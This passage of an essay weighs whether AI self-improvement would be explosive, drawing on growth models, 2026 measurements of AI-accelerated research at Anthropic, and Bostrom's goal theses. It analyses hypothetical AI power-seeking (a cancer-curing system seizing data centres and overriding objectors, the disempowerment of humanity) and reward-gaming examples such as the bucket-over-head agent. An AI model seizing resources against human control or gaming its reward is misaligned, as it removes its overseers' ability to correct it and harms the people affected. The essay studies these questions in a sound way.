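AI could supply them much faster. Let A stand for how efficiently AI software uses computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so the research workforce is proportional to A. If the stock of chips stays fixed, the equation becomes

A′ ∝ A^(λ+1−β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or, as economists write it, λ/β > 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when the research workforce doubles once. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than one further doubling, much as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

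If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the ratio is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 41% longer. In the second case, efficiency still rises without limit, but more slowly than exponentially.

Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion, since the artificial researchers increase in number but don't necessarily become cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Only measurements of AI research itself can show whether the equation's ratio is above or below 1.

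### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that explosive growth would follow. He first argues that the burden of proof falls on those who predict it. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion expect faster growth than this, sustained over several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth usually slows long before that, so Thorstad thinks the hypothesis deserves a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it.

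He then argues that research is like fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, by using far more people and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

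The chip data end more than a decade ago, and none of these figures cover research done by AI. Thorstad applies them to AI because he argues that easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research. He concedes that one obstacle, the amount human researchers must learn before they can contribute, would slow AI less, because machines handle large bodies of knowledge much better.

Walsh borrows a related idea from Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft. Allen described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system such as the mind. Even an exponentially improving AI might then fail to speed up, if the problems grew harder at a faster rate.

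Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability. People can learn to play the piano far more easily than they can improve their ability to learn. He noted in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech but had not improved the method that trained them, and that improving it still took human ingenuity. That example is now out of date. Ord mentions AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code for new AI systems. Walsh's distinction still holds, because a machine can help to build its successor without that successor contributing any more to the machine after it.

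### What the chip record implies

The eighteen-fold fall is also central to Thorstad's case against Bostrom. Bostrom inferred a recalcitrance of 1/I from a history of steady doubling at roughly constant effort, but effort was not constant, so the inference fails. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

His correction is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the chip data. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, whereas the eighteen-fold figure measures the effort needed for one more doubling. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If each doubling took eighteen times the effort by the end, the effort per added transistor had fallen more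 than 100,000-fold.

The economists' condition gives a similar result. Capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so λ/β was around 5, far above 1. Ideas got harder to find, but each new generation of chips added capacity faster than the difficulty rose. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, with a workforce proportional to their capacity, a ratio this high would have produced hyperbolic growth.

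That condition may well not hold. Chip makers also needed factories, which artificial researchers cannot build by thinking alone, however many there are. The ratio for chips may also be quite different from the ratio for AI software. But the best-known figure used to argue against an explosion is compatible with one, so Thorstad's conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind computing power.

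### Computing power and performance

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Thorstad observes that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, each equal gain requires several times as much computing power as the one before, and an exponential rise in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

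Whether progress looks exponential again depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which 400 more points mean roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and odds of winning would be one. He could fairly answer that such odds are a poor measure of intelligence, but Elo points are a poor measure too. The survey also predates most of the progress in general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

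Thorstad's comparison also assumes that an explosion must come from individual machines growing more intelligent. A comment below *Summary*, a digest of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the argument in terms of labour instead. If AI research lowers the price of a year of research work quickly enough, the amount of research can grow hyperbolically even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. A company can use more chips to run more copies of a program without making the program cleverer. According to the comment, machines doing orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people would matter a great deal in practice, even if none were orders of magnitude more intelligent.

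This is the strongest reply to Thorstad, and it shifts the dispute to the value of λ. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may all have the same bad idea, in which case λ is low and the extra copies add little, but they might achieve a great deal if they divide up the work well. The history of computer chess does not show which is more likely.

### Improvements that happen only once

Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a digital copy of a human brain, programmers could soon simplify it or add copies of other brains. A system trained on a small amount of text could then learn from a whole library. Its owners could also move it to more powerful hardware.

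Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into it. New technologies often improve quickly at first, but that does not keep recalcitrance low for long. A comment in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, describes the hardware and library examples as one-off events that have probably happened already. That seems right at least for the library, since developers now train language models on an enormous share of everything people have written.

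Bostrom also suggests that a single insight might turn an ordinary program into a superintelligence, or that a system might start to improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is restating the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. Without these suggestions, Bostrom's case depends mainly on a rapid increase in design effort once machines do the designing.

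### Bottlenecks

If machines eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job becomes ten times faster, but the remaining hour prevents any further speedup. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In AI research, the remaining hour might be spent mining materials, building chip factories or generating electricity. It might also be spent on software that is already close to the best possible.

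The example shows only a limit on how much faster the process can go, which doesn't support Thorstad's remark that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. A tenfold speed-up would still compress ten years of AI progress into one. The limit would also rise to twentyfold if engineers halved the time the bottleneck takes, and they sometimes find a way to do without that step altogether. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that an explosion would happen within days, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would happen over years.

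Experiments are a likely bottleneck because physical processes take time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always chooses deliberately has at most a tenfold advantage over one that does so a tenth of the time, and it approaches that limit as useful hypotheses become rarer. In simulated physical research, where a test took a hundred times as long as in a digital field, even the agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

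The tenfold ceiling follows largely from how Luuk set up the model. His agents choose from hypotheses that the model supplies, and they cannot invent a quicker test. A good scientist often gains most by thinking of a hypothesis nobody had listed, or by designing one experiment that replaces twenty. Luuk's point that waiting slows research is more convincing. He admits that waiting matters much less in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital, although training a large model is a slow and expensive experiment.

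### Physical limits

Every physical process eventually runs into limits. Thorstad again uses the chip industry as his example. As engineers pack more transistors into the same space, chips need more power and become harder to cool. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. His sources for these difficulties date from 2011 to 2020, when many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it already had.

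Walsh also describes mathematical limits. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no computer program can solve every case. For others, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponentially faster machines soon fall behind. He acknowledges that AI programs often use shortcuts that work well enough in practice, but he thinks these shortcuts also have limits.

None of these arguments establishes where the ceiling is, and a physical limit only helps people if it comes early. Walsh sees no reason to think that the ceiling is close to human intelligence, or that it must be far above it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) reply in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a machine's advantage in speed, which Vinge also relied on, would make it very hard to control even if its intelligence stopped growing the day it was switched on.

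### An infinite population in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population. According to Thorstad, their model implied that if the trend continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. The population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth slowed, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

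The forecast was wrong, but the curve behind it was reasonable. Ord describes research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. That is the equation I′ = I² with population in place of intelligence. More people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people, so growth accelerated for a very long time. The acceleration ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so that new technology no longer led to a proportionate increase in the number of people who could come up with new ideas.

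The comment below *Summary* answers Thorstad's point about the burden of proof by citing the long history of hyperbolic growth. It argues that if the world economy has accelerated for most of history, it is hardly extraordinary to expect further acceleration. The population forecast is a strong reason for caution, since it also extended a long and well-supported curve and failed within a lifetime.

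However, the population loop failed at a step that an AI loop would not have. A company with more computing power can run more artificial researchers without waiting for people to have children. Self-improving AI could therefore, in principle, restart the old acceleration. But the new loop may fail at a different step, and few people in 1960 would have guessed where the old one was about to fail.

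Sceptics have had trouble with extrapolation too. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued in 2002 that an S-shaped curve fits Kurzweil's kind of data better than an exponential. Everitt and colleagues report that his curve implied the growth of complexity had peaked around 1990. That is hard to reconcile with later developments in computing. An exponential, a hyperbola and an S-curve can look much alike in their early stages, so past data rarely show which one growth is following.

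### Growth that stops short of infinity

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models takes the infinity literally, since they expect something to prevent it. A hyperbola may still describe part of the process well, and because it rises so steeply, ability can increase enormously in a short time during that part. Growth could therefore level off, as Thorstad expects, after machines had already become far more capable than people.

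Ord shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. If x′ = x log x, for instance, x grows as an exponential of an exponential. The usual economic equation can't produce this kind of growth, because it allows only a fixed power of A.

He also points out that real self-improvement would happen in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, each round of feedback takes as long as the sound needs to travel between them. At a distance of thirty metres that is about a tenth of a second, and the volume rises in steps. For AI, one round might take months or years, since a new model has to exist before it can help to design the next. If that time stays fixed, growth cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the steps become. A true singularity requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero, as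 in Chalmers's speed explosion.

Growth could be explosive even if each generation takes a fixed time. Suppose each generation's gain equals the square of its current level, a stepwise version of I′ = I². Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five generations, or two and a half years at six months each. No real system is likely to follow this sequence, but it shows why proving that there will be no mathematical singularity does little to rule out a dangerous explosion.

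Some forecasts describe rapid but finite growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. In an interview with Haimes (2025), *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI keeps improving but need not improve at an accelerating rate or surpass people by orders of magnitude. He considers this a different claim that needs its own defence. He acknowledged that other researchers have built models that produce an explosion, but said his critics more often fall back on the weaker claim than offer such a model.

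Thorstad is justified in insisting on the difference, because the weaker claim makes the apocalyptic account harder to defend. He argues that if powerful AI emerges slowly, its rivals have more time to compete with it, and people have more time to learn how it behaves and respond. Someone who no longer predicts an explosion but still predicts disaster has to explain why that extra time would not be enough.

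## What measurements of AI research show so far

Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad argued about self-improvement largely from evidence about chips, crops and chess. AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, so since 2025 researchers have been able to measure parts of the self-improvement loop directly. Their results bear on whether AI helps individual researchers get more done, whether it speeds up AI progress as a whole, and whether the faster progress sustains itself. People often treat these three questions as one, but Premise 2 depends on the third. A one-time doubling of every researcher's productivity would make a company move faster for a while without causing runaway growth.

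Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In a short July 2026 study on the economics of recursive self-improvement, listed in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going.

### Help for individual researchers

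The best-controlled figures come from METR's experiments with open-source developers. In early 2025, using AI made their tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A year later, METR (2026) reported that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both later confidence intervals include zero and extend to tasks taking 9% longer.

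The later experiment may miss the largest gains because it sometimes forbids AI, which excludes developers who refuse to work without it. METR thinks such omissions hide the true speed-up, but it still concludes that the AI of late 2025 probably made these developers faster.

Estimates from surveys are larger. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures are self-reported. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew how far developers in earlier studies had misjudged their own speed.

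In informal polls on the office chat system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's earlier staff survey and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

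Counting finished work avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from this that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output (Kwa 2026).

A simple model shows how eight times as much code can lead to twice as much output. Suppose output is the product of coding and everything else, each raised to a power equal to its share of the job. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. The result depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023, and he warns that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Another METR study gives some reason to doubt the quality of AI-written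 code. The people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests.

AI was very likely helping researchers by 2026, and probably much more than in early 2025. How much it helped is uncertain, because the larger figures depend on self-ratings or on code counts that the company supplied.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

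Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for the same chips to run experiments.

Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, gives a best guess in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that quadrupling the speed of research labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relation holds at other speeds, labour would have to become 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of progress, and about 31 times as fast to quadruple it. The 12-fold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would then make progress only about 2.7 times as fast.

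Anthropic's own statements in February 2026 had a similar gap. The median employee in a company survey said Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Both figures are self-reported, and both could be right, because the first is for individual productivity and the second is for the overall speed-up.

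The same caution applies to the share of research that AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A person still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

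That would be a remarkable change, but the index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed would rise steeply only as the human share became small. If Todd's extrapolation is right, most of the effect on speed has yet to appear, so a slow start is poor evidence against a large speedup later.

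### The sceptics' evidence

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* that no explosion is imminent. The post appeared on Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, who later summarised Naam's case. According to Naam, OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also expected each increase in AI's ability to add less research speed than the one before, and faster progress to need exponentially more chips and money. He saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

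OpenAI's data do support the first point. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam has since argued that large groups of agents working together achieve less than many people believe. If he is right, extra copies of a model add little research, and the λ in the economists' equation is low.

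His claim that there was no acceleration depends partly on the starting date. Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, had improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch could not separate the effects of several changes that came at about the same time as reasoning models, including more practice by trial and error and more computing power for each answer.

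Human engineers made those changes, so AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research, and faster progress alone does not show that the loop has started. The pace since then also supports Naam's view. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a gain that took thirteen months. An Epoch data insight from September 2026 put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the best public models were improving only slightly faster than usual.

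The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress has required more resources. According to Smith's summary, they also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

This makes runaway growth less likely, but it can still happen while ideas get harder to find if λ is larger than β, as it was for chip makers. The price per unit of progress has also risen partly because companies have chosen to do ever larger training runs. If AI makes research labour cheap, that price could fall even though the problems are harder. Garicano and Imas have the stronger argument if they can show that the difficulty of research is growing faster than AI's help with it, but a rising price alone isn't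 enough to show this.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a faster pace comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff examined its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key people.

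METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and found that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

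METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, "perhaps ≈80%". If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7.

The attribution to AI depends heavily on ruling out other causes and on what staff told the investigators. Other possible causes include better ideas from people and more chips for experiments rather than training. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had earlier credited human research for the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind an unusually large jump in scores in spring 2026. It said it had confirmed this by interviewing the people who made those gains. At least some of the steeper curve therefore began without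 much help from AI.

The comparison itself also has problems. METR notes that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, at which AI improves fastest, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind can improve faster than its rivals just by catching up. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had listed catching up in the spring as one possible explanation of the apparent acceleration, along with chance and a one-off rise in computing power. It would also explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the best public models from all companies kept to their old trend.

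METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Unreleased models also explain part of the contrast with the public trend. METR's data included three that finished training between July and October 2026, and nobody outside the company could have plotted their scores.

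Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced remarks in which he said that a full account would show rivals how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

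METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, because the investigators came from outside and changed their minds after seeing data that contradicted their expectations. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on chips. Forecasters had also expected less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

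### Why Anthropic's system cards gave lower figures

Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, describing the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more but did not find a sustained doubling of the pace. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, it reported a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Most of the difference comes from which models each estimate included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure, compared with the Haiku card's, to the addition of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. If the latest models lie above the old trend, each one added steepens the recent part of the curve. The estimates also overlap, since METR's confidence interval begins at 1.5. The Opus card and METR's report can therefore both be fair readings of their data.

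The conclusions people draw from these measurements are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks this threshold into two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's work on research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

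The data are consistent with both readings. A central estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and counting only AI's share of the rise would lower it further. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, and the company has reason to expect one because its latest models are the ones that raise the estimate. METR had a related disagreement with Anthropic about older models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

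### How much would have to change without more chips

If training compute did not cause the acceleration, other parts of the process must have sped up by more than the total did. Genewein and colleagues provide figures for a rough calculation using effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. By their figures, each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need about a third as much computing power for the same result. Together, these changes multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10.

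If a model's index score rises by the same amount for every doubling of effective compute, doubling the pace of improvement would require effective compute to grow 11.25 × 11.25, or about 127-fold, each year. If chips and spending still contribute a factor of 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of 34. Their efficiency would have to double about five times a year, up from about 1.6, so algorithmic progress would be roughly three times as fast as before.

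The calculation is crude, because Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how ability grows with effective compute, and their figures describe the whole field rather than Anthropic. But it suggests how much METR's finding requires. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Either AI research at Anthropic changed a great deal in a year, or the index overstates how much the models improved.

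### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that research could change even more abruptly. He notes that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and says that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles such mathematics because a researcher can check the result, and progress often comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. AI systems, he says, have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever they can check their answers and practise thousands of times.

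On this view, Naam's evidence about short tasks is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do next year. A mathematician who measured AI in 2023 would have had equally good reason to think it was far from solving open problems. Patel adds that AI already works at about 10 times human speed and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person.

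The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI's current limits will last, but results in mathematics are easier to check than results in AI research. A computer can often verify a formal proof in minutes. Finding out whether an idea improves a large model may require training one, which takes weeks and many chips, and a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Researchers could give AI thousands of rounds of practice on small experiments, but the resulting system might excel only at small experiments.

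Chips also limit what Patel's tireless researchers could do. If Redwood's relation held that far, 50 times as much labour would make progress about five times as fast, which would still be an enormous change. But the sudden rise of AI in mathematics shows that a skill can appear quickly without a feedback loop, since better proofs did not produce better AI. Someone could accept that AI will soon be the best AI researcher in the world and still doubt that its improvements would keep accelerating.

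### A doubled pace and a runaway one

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. The figure of 1.9 cannot show whether the acceleration compounds. METR obtained it by comparing growth before and after October 2025, and the average for the later period would be the same whether the pace jumped once and stayed there or was still climbing.

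In the economists' equation, the pace of algorithmic progress can double and stay doubled without runaway growth. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the feedback is too weak for runaway growth, and a research workforce growing at a steady rate improves algorithmic efficiency at half that rate. If AI does the research, better software also adds to the workforce. The added workforce growth raises the pace of improvement by half its original value, that increase raises it by another quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the original pace, which lasts as long as the supply of chips keeps growing as before.

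As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a stronger loop gives a larger sum, which has no limit once the ratio reaches 1. A doubling is therefore consistent with a loop that has already produced nearly all of its effect or very little of it. Measurements support the claim that AI helps researchers, and METR's report makes it likely that this help has sped up progress at one company, but the measurements don't yet show that the speed-up sustains itself.

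The dispute would end if outsiders could time successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency. They would take a fixed set of tasks, including some whose answers are hard to check, and record how much computing power each new model needed to reach the same score. They would also need to know how many people and chips the company used for research, to subtract the effect of any increase. With the number of chips held constant, the sixth doubling would take about a third as long as the first if λ were 0.8 and β 0.5, but more than five times as long if λ were 0.5 and β 1. At the pace METR's finding seems to imply, a company would go through six doublings in about 14 months.

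## Whether machines would turn against human aims and prevail

Even runaway improvement in AI would leave people safe if the machines' aims were roughly the same as human aims, or if the machines lacked the power to achieve different ones. The apocalyptic account therefore depends on premise 3, that the machines' aims differ from human aims, and premise 5, that the machines win. Its defenders usually support premise 3 with Bostrom's two theses about goals, which are easier to defend than the conclusion people draw from them.

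### What Bostrom's theses claim

In 2012 Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is good and then do it. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to making paperclips, but it doesn't establish how likely either is.

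Thorstad mentions the suggestion that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would count against orthogonality if the machine also had some motive to act on its moral conclusions. This objection is strongest if intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. If intelligence means only skill at finding means to a given end, orthogonality is close to true by definition. But even a machine that could reflect on its goals might keep bad ones, just as a swindler may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Bostrom's argument requires only that such a machine be possible.

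Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence starts from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). He infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad objects to this inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

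Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, the system has given every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

One cancer death every 3.5 seconds comes to about 9 million a year. Suppose the system could find a cure in ten years with the computers it has, or in five if it seized every data centre in the world and overrode anyone who objected. Seizing them would save 45 million lives. A system that counted only cancer deaths would do it, but one that also rated the loss of human control as badly as a billion deaths would not, even though the extra computers would be equally useful to both. Orthogonality implies that either system could exist, but neither thesis predicts which one engineers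 will build.

Thorstad concludes that the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Slightly wrong goals would not be enough. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since its goals would differ from the ones people want it to have, but it would hardly be dangerous. The cancer system would become dangerous if it judged the loss of human control to be only as bad as 10 million deaths, or if it kept the figure of a billion but found that taking power could prevent two billion deaths.

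Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. According to Thorstad, they define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that in a certain sense most possible goals favour keeping one's options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between a door with one outcome behind it, which is like being switched off, and a door with three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will take the second door three times out of four.

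Thorstad denies that such theorems establish the catastrophic claim. Keeping options open falls far short of subjugating everyone else. The theorems also count all goals equally, but developers try hard to produce goals of a particular kind, so the result matters mainly if developers fail.

### How training can produce the wrong goals

Developers can fail to get the behavior they want because they reward something that only resembles it. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It put a bucket over its head, so that it saw none, and stopped watering. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. One that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

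AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes and then disputes the view that machine learning will generally produce systems whose goals differ from the ones they were trained on, and that a randomly wrong goal in a superhuman system would probably be bad enough to cause extinction. Thorstad replies that no known example comes close to showing misalignment on that scale, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. One such system hoards keys, a mistake that a language model can explain.

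The examples show that a system can perform well in training and still have the wrong goal, but not how wrong the goals of more capable systems would be. Broad training could make such errors rarer while making the remaining ones harder to find.

### Pinker on the urge to dominate

Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans. Natural selection has produced this desire in many animals because dominating rivals can help them win mates and status. No similar pressure shapes a tool that engineers design to solve problems. The comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote a passage in which he ridicules the idea of such a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling the discussion of AI's existential threat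 "unmoored from evolutionary biology".

The commenters reply that Pinker has overlooked instrumental convergence. A machine could seize power because power is useful, without enjoying it, as in the example of the cancer system and its data centres. According to *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, the philosopher Phil Torres makes a related complaint about Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, accusing him of attacking straw men, including in his discussion of superintelligence with the wrong values.

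Pinker's point about evolution is sound, and it removes one bad reason to expect machines to behave like ambitious men. But his distinction between being clever and wanting something is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so the two agree on more than either side usually admits. They disagree mainly about whether a machine would pursue its goal without regard to anything else.

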